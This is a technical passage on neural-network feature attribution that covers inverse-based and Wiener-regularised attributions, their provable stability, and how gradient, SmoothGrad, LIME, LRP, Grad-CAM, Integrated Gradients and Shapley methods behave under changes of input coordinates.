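Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, learn an inverse for each whole layer at once, which avoids the double counting. Starting from the top, they fit a linear map that reconstructs the activations X of a layer from the signal R that has already come back to the layer above:

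W = XRᵀ(RRᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Each column of X and R is one training example with the mean subtracted, and λ penalises large weights. When the input coordinates change, X becomes AX at the bottom layer and R stays the same, so W becomes AW. Unlike a constant added to S, this penalty preserves equivariance in the input because it acts on the side of R, but it makes the result depend on the units of hidden neurons. Deng and colleagues also add the mean back, so their method returns a point in input space, which becomes Ax + b like any other input, and only the difference between two such points is a displacement.

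In their experiments, the resulting heatmaps changed markedly when they asked about a different class, while those of most modified backpropagation methods did not.

### Wiener inverses

A penalty on the output side also has a statistical interpretation. Suppose the outputs are uncertain, with a noise covariance N. The best linear estimate of the input change behind an observed output change Δy is then the Wiener inverse,

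a = SJᵀ(JSJᵀ + N)⁻¹Δy

With N = 0 this is the formula for patterns, and larger N shrinks the estimate towards zero. The proof still applies because N is defined on the outputs, which a change of input coordinates does not affect. In the example with gradient (3, 4), a noise variance of 25 halves the attribution to (0.06, 0.08). Multiplying feature 1 by 10 then changes it to (0.6, 0.08), as the vector law requires. The shrinkage also makes a stability bound possible when J is nearly singular.

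Shu builds a practical version for existing networks. The aim is to show what a chosen hidden feature picked up from a particular input. Older methods search for any input that reproduces the feature, and since many do, the result depends on where the search starts and on what it assumes about natural images. Shu instead goes back from the feature layer by layer, using the Jacobians at the input in question. In theory each step should correct the backpropagated signal with two metrics, M₁ for the earlier layer and M₂ for the later one:

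M₁⁻¹JᵀM₂

If M₁⁻¹ is the earlier layer's covariance S and M₂ is (JSJᵀ + N)⁻¹, this is exactly the Wiener inverse.

Estimating both metrics for every input would be impractical, so Shu learns the correction from a calibration set. The method backpropagates the later layer's activations, divided by the number of channels, and fits a matrix that turns the result into an estimate of the earlier layer's activations. It then passes the estimate forward through the Jacobian, compares the result with the state it should have produced, and uses a second fitted matrix to correct the remaining error.

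A fitted matrix of this kind can preserve the vector law. If r is the backpropagated signal and h the activation to estimate, the least-squares fit is

K = E(hrᵀ) E(rrᵀ)⁻¹

Under a change of coordinates A, h becomes Ah and r becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀr. The fitted K then becomes AKAᵀ, so the estimate Kr becomes AKr and transforms as h does. K therefore converts a covector into a vector in any coordinates, which no fixed rule could do.

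This argument holds for Shu's method only if the fit does not penalise large entries in K. Since K has no constant term, the data must also be centred if the origin may move. The matrices mix channels but not positions, so the law covers a change from red, green and blue to brightness and colour differences, but not a change that mixes pixels. Because the method starts each step from the later layer's activations, rescaling that layer's channels can change the result, much as rescaling can move Zhuang and colleagues' nearest boundary point.

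The method worked on convolutional networks, vision transformers and the language model GPT-2 small. An empty target produced an empty image, and using the Jacobians from a different input redirected the result to that input, so the method was not returning the same image every time. In GPT-2, Shu tested sentences that contain a distractor noun as well as the noun the verb must agree with. On a measure of how the signal divides between the two nouns, the corrected signal was 0.046 further towards the right noun than raw backpropagation, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.066. Shu does not treat the recovered input as a cause of the prediction, and tests the influence of hidden features separately by intervening on them.

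## When inverse-based attributions are provably stable

An inverse magnifies whatever the model shrinks, so an inverse-based attribution can change a lot if some change in the input barely affects the model's output. Unlike proofs of equivariance, proofs of stability therefore need a limit on how much the model shrinks distances.

Suppose a model F has as many outputs as inputs and, for all x and y,

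m‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

L is the Lipschitz constant of the model F, and m is the smallest factor by which F stretches a distance. If m is positive, no two inputs share an output, so F is invertible on the region where the inequality holds, as *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (2023) points out. The inverse has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/m.

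### Finite output steps

Let the attribution be the input change that produces a fixed output step Δ:

φ(x) = F⁻¹(F(x) + Δ) − x

Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + L/m:

1. Two inputs at distance d have outputs at most Ld apart.
2. Adding Δ to both outputs leaves the distance between them unchanged.
3. F⁻¹ multiplies distances by at most 1/m, so the two preimages are at most Ld/m apart.
4. Subtracting the two original inputs adds at most d.

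The proof assumes that the model can actually produce the output F(x) + Δ. A probability of 0.9, for example, cannot rise by 0.2.

For example, let F(x) be 5x for negative x and x for positive x, so that m = 1 and L = 5. For an output step of 5, the attribution is 1 when x is below −1 and 5 when x is above 0. In between, it rises with a slope of 4, which is within the bound of 6. The attribution has no jump even though the model has a kink at zero.

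With a single input, the slope of an invertible F cannot change sign, and the bound improves to L/m − 1, which is exactly 4 here. With two inputs, the bound 1 + L/m can be almost exact. For example, a map can rotate each point of the plane about the origin by an angle that grows very slowly with the point's distance from the origin. Such a map hardly distorts distances locally, so L/m can be close to 1. But at points far enough apart, its Jacobians are nearly opposite rotations, so the attribution's Lipschitz constant is close to 2.

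The same argument applies to the explanations of Zhuang and colleagues, who take the difference between the input and a version of it on the boundary between two classes. They find the boundary point by projecting the features onto a flat surface. A projection never increases distances, so the constant is again at most 1 + L/m, as long as the two classes being compared stay the same.

Zhuang and colleagues build their network from additive blocks, which add a function H of one half of the input to the other half. If H has Lipschitz constant c, the block and its inverse each stretch distances by at most a factor of 1 + c, so L/m is at most (1 + c)²ᵏ for a chain of k blocks. With c = 1 and ten blocks, this bound is about a million, which may be too large to be useful.

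Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, prove that additive blocks always have global bounds of this kind. Affine blocks, which also multiply one half of the input by a function of the other, do not. The table gives their measurements for invertible networks that classify small photographs.

| Blocks | Penalty in training | Test accuracy | Smallest singular value of J | Largest singular value of J | Condition number |
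| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| additive | none | 89.7% | 0.061 | 4,400 | 72,000 |
| additive | finite differences | 89.7% | 0.087 | 26 | 300 |
| affine | none | 89.1% | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² | 1,700 | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| affine | finite differences | 89.5% | 0.096 | 15 | 160 |

L is at least the largest singular value and m is at most the smallest, so L/m is at least the condition number. For the affine network without a penalty, the stability bound is therefore at least 8.6 × 10¹⁴. This network is invertible in theory, but when Behrmann and colleagues tried to reconstruct its inputs, the error was infinite.

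The finite-difference penalty takes a small random step in the input and penalises the resulting change in the output, then does the same for the inverse. It reduced the condition number by a factor of about 240 for the additive network and more than a trillion for the affine one, with no loss of accuracy. Developers can therefore make an invertible classifier's inverse much more stable by training for stability.

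But training controls the inverse only near the training data. Behrmann and colleagues also tested Glow, an affine image generator whose training objective already discourages small singular values. It almost perfectly reconstructed photographs from the data set it was trained on, but its reconstructions were infinite for 37% of a set of texture images and for every image of random noise. People often want explanations for unusual inputs, where such an inverse is least reliable.

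### Infinitesimal steps

The local inverse attribution J(x)⁻¹Δy requires a further assumption, because it depends on the Jacobian at x and the Jacobian may change quickly. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of J, so that ‖J(x) − J(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖, and let every singular value of J be at least m. For any two invertible matrices P and Q,

P⁻¹ − Q⁻¹ = P⁻¹(Q − P)Q⁻¹

which one can check by multiplying out the right-hand side. Now take P = J(x) and Q = J(y). The outer factors have norm at most 1/m and the middle one has norm at most K‖x − y‖, so

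‖J(x)⁻¹ − J(y)⁻¹‖ ≤ (K/m²)‖x − y‖

The inverse-based attribution for an output change Δy has a Lipschitz constant of at most K‖Δy‖/m², while a gradient attribution has a constant of at most K, with no condition on m.

Pseudo-inverses obey almost the same bound if the rank of J never changes. Xu (2018), in *On the perturbation of the Moore–Penrose inverse of a matrix*, lists the constants by which one must multiply K/m²: √2 if J is rectangular and has the highest rank its shape allows, and about 1.62 if its rank is lower. For a model with one output, there is an exact formula. If the gradients at two inputs are g and h, the pseudo-inverse attributions for an output step of 1 differ by

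‖g/‖g‖² − h/‖h‖²‖ = ‖g − h‖ / (‖g‖‖h‖)

Explaining one prediction does not require knowing m for the whole input space. *Learning Arithmetic Formulas in the Presence of Noise* (2023) gives a bound that uses the smallest singular value σ of only one of the two matrices. If the matrix changes by at most σ/2, its pseudo-inverse changes by at most 3/σ² times as much. With σ = 0.1 and K = 1, the ratio is at most 300 for all inputs within 0.05 of x.

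### Flat regions

The function tanh(x) rises steeply around zero and levels off towards 1 as x grows. Its slope is never zero, so the slope has an inverse at every x, but no positive m is a lower bound on the slope for all x.

| x | Slope | Inverse slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.0099 | 101 |
| 3.1 | 0.0081 | 124 |

Between these inputs, the gradient changes by 0.0018 and the inverse slope changes by 22, so their Lipschitz ratios are about 0.018 and 223. The inverse is about 12,500 times less stable, matching the exact formula's product of 101 × 124.

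This comparison is a little unfair to the inverse. The gradient falls by 18% and the inverse slope rises by 22%, so a measure of percentage change, such as those of Agarwal and colleagues, would give them similar scores. The inverse slope changes more in absolute terms mainly because it is larger to begin with. That absolute change still matters to anyone who uses the attribution to decide how far to move the input.

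The linear answer is also misleading here. With an inverse slope of 101, raising the output by 1 should take an input change of 101, but tanh(3) is already 0.995 and the function never reaches 1. Raising the output by 0.001 is possible and takes an input change of 0.113 from x = 3 and 0.142 from x = 3.1.

On a limited range, the proof works, but its bound can be very loose. For tanh between −3 and 3, K is about 0.77 and m is 0.0099, so the bound K/m² is about 7,900, while the largest ratio that actually occurs is about 202. The bound is loose because it combines the sharpest bend in the curve with its flattest part, which are in different places.

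Saturation is common in classifiers and often desirable. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues, 2018) describes unstable inverses as the counterpart of adversarial examples. An adversarial example is a small input change that has a large effect on the output, whereas an inverse is unstable when large input changes barely affect the output. A good classifier should ignore many large changes, such as a different background, and the better it does this, the less stable its exact inverse will be.

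### Kinks and changes of rank

In a ReLU network, J is constant within flat-sided regions of the input space and jumps at their borders. The local inverse attribution doesn't change inside a region, but no finite K holds across a border. In the earlier example with slopes 5 and 1, the local attribution for an output step of 5 jumps from 1 to 5 at zero, whereas the finite-step attribution rises gradually. Finite steps are therefore an advantage for invertible ReLU networks.

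*A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning* (Katende, 2026) states a theorem that seems to avoid this problem. It bounds the drift of any attribution that is a Lipschitz function of the Jacobian J, using the sizes of several of the model's derivatives but not K. The assumptions allow ReLU units, so max(0, x) is a counterexample, because its gradient never exceeds 1 but jumps at zero. The theorem needs the added condition that J is Lipschitz. In Katende's experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, measures based on the singular values of J correlated only weakly with the drift of the gradient from one input to the next. This is less surprising given that the bound on the gradient's drift contains K and no singular values.

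Crossing a border can also make the inverse much larger. When a unit switches off, its row disappears from the layer's matrix. For example, a layer with three units whose weights are (1, 0), (1, 0.1) and (0, 1) has singular values 1.42 and 1.00. If the third unit switches off, the two remaining rows are almost parallel and the smaller singular value falls to 0.07. The maximum factor by which the pseudo-inverse can magnify a signal then rises from 1 to 14.

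In their 2018 paper, Behrmann and colleagues prove more generally that the smallest nonzero singular value must be small if the remaining rows overlap only slightly with the one that disappeared. In the three-unit example, their result implies a value of at most 0.14. Replacing ReLU with a function that never becomes completely flat prevents the loss of information but does not improve stability much, because a slope of 0.01 for negative values still means an inverse slope of 100.

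If all the units that respond to some direction switch off, J loses rank. Xu notes that the pseudo-inverse is continuous only where the rank stays constant. For example, the pseudo-inverse of 0 is 0, but the pseudo-inverse of 0.001 is 1,000. One of Xu's examples compares the diagonal matrices with entries (1, 0) and (1/(1 + 2τ), τ). When τ = 0.01, the matrices differ by less than 0.02 in every entry, but their pseudo-inverses have diagonal entries (1, 0) and (1.02, 100).

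Inverse-based attributions can be unstable for smooth models too. The slope of f(x) = x² is 2x, so the pseudo-inverse attribution for an output step of 1 is 1/(2x) when x ≠ 0 and 0 when x = 0. It is −50 at x = −0.01 and 50 at x = 0.01.

Every exact inverse, meaning an attribution a that satisfies g·a = 1 for the gradient g, has length at least 1/‖g‖. Near an isolated maximum or minimum of a smooth model, the gradient approaches zero, so every such attribution grows without limit. An attribution with a finite Lipschitz constant stays bounded in a bounded region. For these models, then, a stable attribution cannot be an exact inverse everywhere.

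### The Wiener inverse and its bias

The Wiener inverse gives up exactness. For one feature with variance 1 and an assumed output noise of variance r, it is

a = g/(g² + r)

for an output step of 1. The table applies this to tanh with r = 0.01. Its last column shows how much of the requested step the attribution would produce if the slope stayed the same, which is g·a = g²/(g² + r).

| x | Slope | Exact inverse | Wiener inverse | Share of the step produced |
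| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 2.4 | 2.25 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.071 | 14 | 4.7 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.0099 | 101 | 0.98 | 1% |
| 3.1 | 0.0081 | 124 | 0.80 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.0013 | 746 | 0.13 | 0.02% |

Between 3 and 3.1 the attribution now moves by 0.17 instead of 22. Its Lipschitz constant is at most K/r, because the slope g changes by at most K times the change in x, and the derivative of a with respect to g is at most 1/r in absolute value. That derivative is (r − g²)/(g² + r)², whose absolute value is at most 1/(g² + r), and therefore at most 1/r. For tanh this gives a bound of 77, although the true maximum is about 5.

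The bound cannot be improved in general. For x² with r = 0.01, the attribution 2x/(4x² + r) passes smoothly through zero with slope 2/0.01 = 200, which is exactly K/r.

The same bound holds for one output and any number of uncorrelated features with variance 1. With several outputs, write W(J) for Jᵀ(JJᵀ + rI)⁻¹. An identity much like the earlier one gives

W(P) − W(Q) = (PᵀP + rI)⁻¹ [ Pᵀ(Q − P)Qᵀ + r(P − Q)ᵀ ] (QQᵀ + rI)⁻¹

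The matrices (PᵀP + rI)⁻¹Pᵀ and Qᵀ(QQᵀ + rI)⁻¹ each have norm at most 1/(2√r), so the first term in the brackets contributes at most ‖P − Q‖/(4r). The second contributes at most ‖P − Q‖/r. The Lipschitz constant for an output change Δy is therefore at most 5K‖Δy‖/(4r). This bound does not depend on m or the rank of J, so it holds even when J has small singular values or changes rank. It does still depend on K. For max(0, x), for example, the Wiener attribution jumps from 0 to 0.99 at zero, and removing that jump requires smoothing the model or its gradients.

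The Wiener inverse gains stability but biases attributions towards zero where the model is flat. At x = 4, an exact inverse would give a very large value, because a very large change is needed for any effect, but the Wiener inverse gives almost zero. Worse, the attributions at x = 0 and x = 3 are nearly equal, 0.99 and 0.98, although the slopes differ by a factor of 100. The value at 0 is small because a small change is enough, while the value at 3 is small because the method has shrunk it from 101. A user can only distinguish the two cases by also checking the share in the last column, so it would be sensible to report that share with every regularised attribution.

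The choice of r determines which slopes count as flat. With variance 1, the attribution produces half the requested step when the slope is √r, here 0.1, and less than half when the slope is smaller. Raising r makes the attribution more stable but also enlarges the region where it is badly biased.

### Why an ordinary ridge penalty breaks the vector law

The full Wiener inverse, SJᵀ(JSJᵀ + N)⁻¹, obeys the vector law as long as the input covariance S changes with the coordinates.

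An ordinary ridge penalty replaces S with the identity matrix in every coordinate system. For one feature with slope g, rescaling by a factor c changes the slope to g/c, and the ridge formula gives

(g/c) / (g²/c² + r) = cg / (g² + c²r)

When a feature is multiplied by c, the vector law requires its attribution to become cg/(g² + r). For a nonzero slope, the ridge formula gives this value only if r = 0 or c = ±1. At x = 3 in the tanh example, multiplying the feature by 10 should change the attribution from 0.98 to 9.8, but the ridge formula gives 0.099. The Wiener formula gives 9.8 if one also changes the variance from 1 to 100.

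Ridge adds r times the squared length of the input change d to the squared error in the output, so it adds squared kilometres to squared hours. The Wiener inverse penalises dᵀS⁻¹d, which measures each change relative to how much the data vary.

Statisticians know this fault from ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients of a linear model. *Characterizing the invariances of learning algorithms using category theory* (2019) derives the one-feature counterexample for ridge regression and shows that, among invertible changes of the inputs, the method is equivariant only under rotations and reflections. The usual remedy, according to *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), is to standardise the features first, which corrects for changes of units but not for changes that mix features. *Fitted value shrinkage* (2023) shrinks the model's predictions instead of its coefficients, which keeps the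 results the same under every invertible linear change. In simulations it performed about as well as ridge regression. So there seems to be no general conflict between regularisation and coordinate equivariance.

Shu's layer-by-layer method uses a ridge penalty in practice. The penalty is set to 1% of the average squared size of the backpropagated signal, so it adapts if all channels change scale by the same factor. If they change by different factors, the fitted maps obey the vector law only approximately. Shu also proves a result called stability, but it concerns how errors in one layer's estimate accumulate on the way back to the input, not how the explanations of two inputs compare.

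### Distances that depend on the units

These constants all depend on Euclidean lengths, so a change of coordinates A can multiply an equivariant method's Lipschitz constant by up to the condition number of A. The worst case occurs when changing the input along the direction A stretches least changes the attribution along the direction A stretches most.

Suppose that adding one hour to a delivery changes the attribution's distance entry by one kilometre. The ratio of the attribution's change to the input's change is 1 in kilometres and hours, but 1,000 in metres and hours. If adding one kilometre instead changes the time entry by one hour, switching to metres reduces the ratio from 1 to 0.001. Someone could therefore get a better stability score by choosing different units.

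It makes little sense to call an inverse-based attribution more or less stable than the gradient without naming the input's unit. With one feature, multiplying all values by c multiplies both the change in an inverse-based attribution and the change in the input by c, so their ratio stays the same. The gradient's ratio is divided by c². In the tanh example, the inverse was about 12,500 times less stable than the gradient. Measuring x in a unit 112 times as large would multiply the gradient's ratio by 112², making the two about equally stable.

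Measuring distance by the covariance of the data removes this dependence:

d(x, y)² = (x − y)ᵀS⁻¹(x − y)

In new coordinates the difference x − y becomes A(x − y) and S⁻¹ becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀS⁻¹A⁻¹, so the factors of A cancel. Measuring both the input change and the attribution change this way gives an equivariant method the same Lipschitz constant in all coordinates. In the first delivery example, with uncorrelated features and standard deviations of 5 kilometres and half an hour, the attribution changes by 0.2 standard deviations and the input by 2, so the ratio is 0.1 whether distances are in kilometres or metres.

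Whitening the data turns S into the identity matrix and this distance into ordinary length, so the bound for the Wiener inverse, 5K‖Δy‖/(4r), still applies with K measured in whitened coordinates. Different starting coordinates lead to whitened coordinates that differ by at most a rotation or reflection and a shift, which leave K unchanged. This calculation therefore establishes both stability and coordinate equivariance, provided that K is finite and S is invertible.

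But covariance distance changes which inputs count as nearby. If two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, brightening both by 0.1 moves the image by a distance of 0.1. Brightening one and darkening the other by 0.1 moves it by 1.4, because neighbouring pixels rarely differ that way. The two changes have the same Euclidean length and may be equally hard to see. An attribution that changes a lot under faint pixel noise can therefore look stable, because covariance distance treats the noise as a large change. This is a serious drawback for anyone worried about tampering, and a distance based on what people can perceive may be a better choice.

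### Choosing and estimating the covariance

Equivariance dictates how S must change with the coordinates, but not which S to start with. Two delivery companies may use the same cost model, with gradient (3, 2) in euros per kilometre and per hour. Suppose distance and time are uncorrelated at both, with a variance of 1 for hours. The variance of distance is 4 at the city company and 100 at the rural one. Without regularisation, the covariance-weighted attribution for an extra €1 is then

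city: (0.30, 0.050)

rural: (0.33, 0.002)

Both results satisfy the vector law and produce the extra euro. They differ because long trips are a common reason for high costs at the rural company, while long durations hardly matter there by comparison. An explanation of this kind always refers to a population, which should be named.

S could vary with the input, for instance by using a separate covariance for each predicted class. The attribution can then jump when the predicted class changes, even if J does not. Computing S from the nearest examples in the data would make the change more gradual, but finding those examples again requires a distance. If that distance is ordinary length, changing units can change which examples are nearest and break the vector law.

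Equivariance and the stability proof still hold when S is estimated from a finite sample, as long as the same estimate is used for all inputs. The estimation error shifts the attributions for all inputs in a consistent way, so it won't show up in a test that perturbs the input.

The sampling error can still be large. For a colour photograph with 150,528 features, Sg requires only the covariance of each feature with g·x, not all of the more than 11 billion distinct entries in the covariance matrix. With 10,000 photographs, the sampling error in each corresponding correlation is about 0.01, which is small enough if a few features matter a lot. But if the output depended equally on all the features and they were uncorrelated, each true correlation would be only about 0.0026, and noise would dominate the map. The problem is less severe in real photographs because their pixels are correlated.

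*Penalization-induced shrinking without rotation in high dimensional GLM regression* (2022) distinguishes an "oracle" penalty, which uses the true population covariance, from an "empirical" one, which uses an estimate. It notes that the true covariance is usually unknown. When data are scarce, one can take a weighted average of the estimate and a covariance from a larger, related data set. Unlike adding a constant to the diagonal, this preserves equivariance if the weights are fixed, because the average then transforms in the same way as the two matrices.

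## How common methods behave under a change of coordinates

The covariance-weighted inverse obeys the vector law for every invertible linear map, but none of the commonly used methods do, and they fail in different ways. As before, z = Ax + b are the new coordinates, and g is the gradient in the old coordinates.

### Gradients and gradient times input

The gradient obeys the covector law, which agrees with the vector law for every model only if A is a rotation or a reflection.

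Showing absolute values, as most heatmaps do, loses even this agreement. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same absolute values, but a 45° rotation turns the first into (0, 1.41) and the second into (1.41, 0), so the new heatmap can't be worked out from the old one.

Gradient times input is score-invariant under a change of units, because the factors cancel:

cᵢxᵢ · gᵢ/cᵢ = xᵢgᵢ

A shift changes gradient-times-input scores because it changes the input but not the gradient, so each entry becomes (xᵢ + bᵢ)gᵢ. A linear mixture changes the individual entries but preserves their sum, since (Ax)ᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀg = xᵀg. *Same Function, Different Gradients* describes the same pattern for scores on a model's weights. Taylor scores stay the same when one factor grows and another shrinks to match, but not under mixing.

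The sensitivity to shifts is easy to exploit. Suppose somebody wants gradient times input to return a chosen picture s for one particular image x. Shifting every image by

bᵢ = sᵢ/gᵢ − xᵢ

achieves this wherever gᵢ is not zero, and correcting the first-layer biases keeps every prediction the same. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* used a shift of this kind in 2017 with a hand-drawn cat as the target.

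The same paper tested several methods on handwritten digits. The network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and an accuracy of 98.3%. A second network, which differed only in its first-layer biases, received the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. The gradient, Guided Backprop and PatternNet produced identical heatmaps for both networks. The table shows the results for the methods that divide up the prediction, including results from a second test that added a picture of checkered boxes instead of a constant.

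| Method | 1 subtracted from every pixel | Checkered picture added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | changes | changes |
| LRP | changes | changes |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | changes | changes |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | same | changes |
| PatternAttribution | same | same |

The "black" baseline was a rule that gave every pixel the smallest value in the data, so the baseline shifts with the data when all pixels shift by the same amount. Adding the checkered picture makes a black image checkered, but the rule still returns a uniform image, so the checkered boxes appear in the attribution. Converting the old baseline along with the input would have prevented both failures of Integrated Gradients, because the shift cancels in x − x′. This remedy doesn't work for gradient times input, which has no baseline to convert.

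### Methods that sample around the input

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, so its result depends on how large the noise is in each direction. If the noise has the same standard deviation σ in every new coordinate, it has the covariance σ²(AᵀA)⁻¹ in the old ones. This equals the original σ²I only if A is a rotation or reflection.

Suppose f(x) = x³ is the cost in euros of a distance of x kilometres. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noise with standard deviation σ, which gives 3(x² + σ²). At x = 1 and σ = 1, this is €6 per kilometre. If the distance is then measured in metres but σ stays at 1, the noise has a standard deviation of one metre instead of one kilometre. SmoothGrad now returns about €0.003 per metre, half the €0.006 that the covector law requires.

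Converting the noise too, by replacing its covariance N with ANAᵀ, makes SmoothGrad satisfy the covector law for every invertible linear map. Setting σ as a percentage of the pixel range does this automatically when all pixels change scale together, but a table of features in different units needs a separate σ for each feature. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), which computes attributions for wavelets (localised patterns of different sizes) instead of pixels, adds SmoothGrad's noise to the image before transforming it, so the pixel and wavelet descriptions share the same noise.

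LIME has the same weakness when it samples numerical features and weights the samples by distance. If the samples and weights stay fixed, the same linear function fits best after a change of coordinates, so the coefficients obey the covector law. But a neighbourhood of width 1 contains different inputs in kilometres than in metres. In the cubic example, a least-squares fit to Gaussian samples has the same slopes as SmoothGrad, €6 per kilometre and €0.003 per metre.

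The version of LIME that switches features on and off has coefficients in units of the prediction. Changing a feature's unit therefore doesn't affect them, provided that the replacement values are converted and the sample weights depend only on which features are switched on. Mixing features does change the coefficients, because switching off "delay" is a different intervention from switching off "hours".

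Experiments that test how a method responds to a change of coordinates need to account for the method's randomness. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* points out that rerunning LIME, or a sampling-based version of SHAP, on the same input changes the attributions. If the attributions for two representations differ by less than this variation between reruns, the difference is not evidence that the change of representation affected them.

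### Layer-wise rules and Grad-CAM

Changing the input coordinates leaves every hidden activation unchanged, so in LRP only the last step of the backward pass, from the first hidden layer to the input, can change. Whether and how it changes depends on the rule for dividing up relevance.

The basic rule divides each neuron's relevance in proportion to xᵢwᵢⱼ, so it behaves much like gradient times input: changes of unit cancel and shifts do not. Another rule, often used for inputs with no natural zero, divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights wᵢⱼ². It ignores shifts, because they don't affect the weights, but fails under changes of unit. A third rule, designed for pixels, uses the lowest and highest values that each feature can take, lᵢ and hᵢ:

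xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢ max(0, wᵢⱼ) − hᵢ min(0, wᵢⱼ)

This quantity stays the same under both changes if the limits are converted with the input. The table applies the rules to the delivery model, 3 × kilometres + 2 × hours, treated as a single neuron with relevance 32. The lower limits are zero kilometres and zero hours.

| Rule | Kilometres, hours | Metres, hours | Kilometres beyond 5, hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
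| Basic | (30, 2) | (30, 2) | (28.2, 3.8) |
| Squared weights | (22.2, 9.8) | (0.00007, 32) | (22.2, 9.8) |
| With limits | (30, 2) | (30, 2) | (30, 2) |

A claim that LRP is or isn't invariant should therefore specify which LRP rule it refers to. The variant that adds ε to the denominator also depends on the units of hidden neurons, because multiplying a neuron's activation by 10 makes the same ε ten times smaller relative to the denominator.

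Grad-CAM doesn't respond to input coordinates at all, because it uses only hidden activations and their gradients. The changes that could matter to it are those in the hidden layer. Suppose a matrix M mixes the channels in the same way at every position, and the next layer undoes the mixture. The activations A(p) at position p become MA(p), and the averaged gradients α become (M⁻¹)ᵀα. Then

((M⁻¹)ᵀα)ᵀ MA(p) = αᵀM⁻¹MA(p) = αᵀA(p)

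The weighted sum stays the same at every position, and so does the map. But adding a constant to a channel changes the map, because it raises or lowers the sum at every position before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero.

LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, lacks this invariance because it sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying the gradients by the activations. For example, if two channels have activations (1, 1) and gradients (1, −1) at some position, LayerCAM returns 1. Replacing the first channel with the sum of both changes the activations to (2, 1) and the gradients to (1, −2), and LayerCAM then returns 2. Grad-CAM's formula, with these gradients as the weights, returns zero in both cases.

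### Integrated Gradients and Shapley values on a curved scale

Integrated Gradients multiplies the change in each feature, Δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ′, by the average gradient ḡᵢ along the straight line from the baseline. An affine change of coordinates x ↦ Ax + b keeps this line straight, so Δ becomes AΔ and ḡ becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀḡ. For changes of unit, A is diagonal, so the scaling factors cancel in each product and the scores stay the same.

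A nonlinear change of scale is different. Take f = x₁x₂ with baseline (1, 1) and input (4, 2), so that the prediction rises from 1 to 8. Along the straight line, x₂ averages 1.5 and x₁ averages 2.5, so the attributions are

3 × 1.5 = 4.5 and 1 × 2.5 = 2.5

Now describe the features by their logarithms, u₁ = ln x₁ and u₂ = ln x₂. The model becomes exp(u₁ + u₂), whose two partial derivatives are always equal. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1.386, 0.693). The average gradient along the new line is 7/ln 8 = 3.366 for both features, so the attributions are

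1.386 × 3.366 = 4.67 and 0.693 × 3.366 = 2.33

Both pairs add up to 7. The pairs differ because a straight line in the logarithms of the features is a curve in the original features. Its midpoint is (2, 1.41) instead of (2.5, 1.5).

Baseline Shapley values depend only on the predictions at four points, which are 1 at (1, 1), 4 at (4, 1), 2 at (1, 2) and 8 at (4, 2). Feature 1 gets ½(3 + 6) = 4.5 and feature 2 gets ½(1 + 4) = 2.5. Taking logarithms of the features changes the coordinates of the four points but not the predictions there, so the attributions stay the same. The same is true of any invertible map applied to each feature separately.

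The axioms that Sundararajan and Najmi use to single out each method help explain the difference. One axiom for Integrated Gradients is proportionality, which requires the attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. In logarithms the example meets both conditions, and ln 4 is twice ln 2, so feature 1 must get twice as much attribution as feature 2. In the original features, the model does not depend on x₁ + x₂ alone, so the axiom doesn't apply. The corresponding axiom for baseline Shapley is demand monotonicity, which requires that if the model never decreases in a feature, raising that feature cannot lower its attribution. This axiom depends only on the order of the values, which logarithms preserve.

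The baseline has to be the same input in both descriptions. A default such as the average of the data usually gives a different input in each. For example, the average of 1 and 16 is 8.5, but the average of their logarithms is the logarithm of 4.

SHAP with exact conditional expectations behaves like baseline Shapley, since "X agrees with x on S" is the same event on any scale. Estimating these expectations is harder, because two examples rarely share an exact numerical value. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting examples as equal if they differed by less than 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, and the two tolerances gave different attributions. A tolerance set in standard deviations matches the same examples after a change of unit, but not after a switch to logarithms.

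### Mixing features

For f = x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley both return (1, 1). In the new coordinates z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₂, the input is (2, 1), the model is z₁, and both methods return (2, 0). The vector law requires (2, 1) and the covector law requires (1, 0), so the methods satisfy neither.

No other law could describe them either. The table adds a second model, again with a zero baseline.

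| Model and input | Attribution in x | Attribution in z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| ½x₁ + x₂ at (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) |

The old attributions and the change of coordinates are the same in both rows, but the new attributions differ. The old attributions and the change of coordinates therefore don't determine the new attributions.

The missing information is in the products of each feature's change with every other feature's gradient. The matrix E = Δḡᵀ has these products off its diagonal and the Integrated Gradients scores on its diagonal. In new coordinates, E becomes AEA⁻¹. The individual scores can change, but their sum, the trace of E, stays the same, which is why completeness holds in every basis.

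Costanza and Simpson (2025), in *Riemannian Integrated Gradients*, develop this view for perpendicular axes of unit length and conclude that each basis provides a different explanation. As a natural choice, they propose the eigenvectors of the symmetric part of the matrix, which make the attributions equal to its eigenvalues. In ordinary flat space, these are

½(Δ·ḡ + ‖Δ‖‖ḡ‖) and ½(Δ·ḡ − ‖Δ‖‖ḡ‖)

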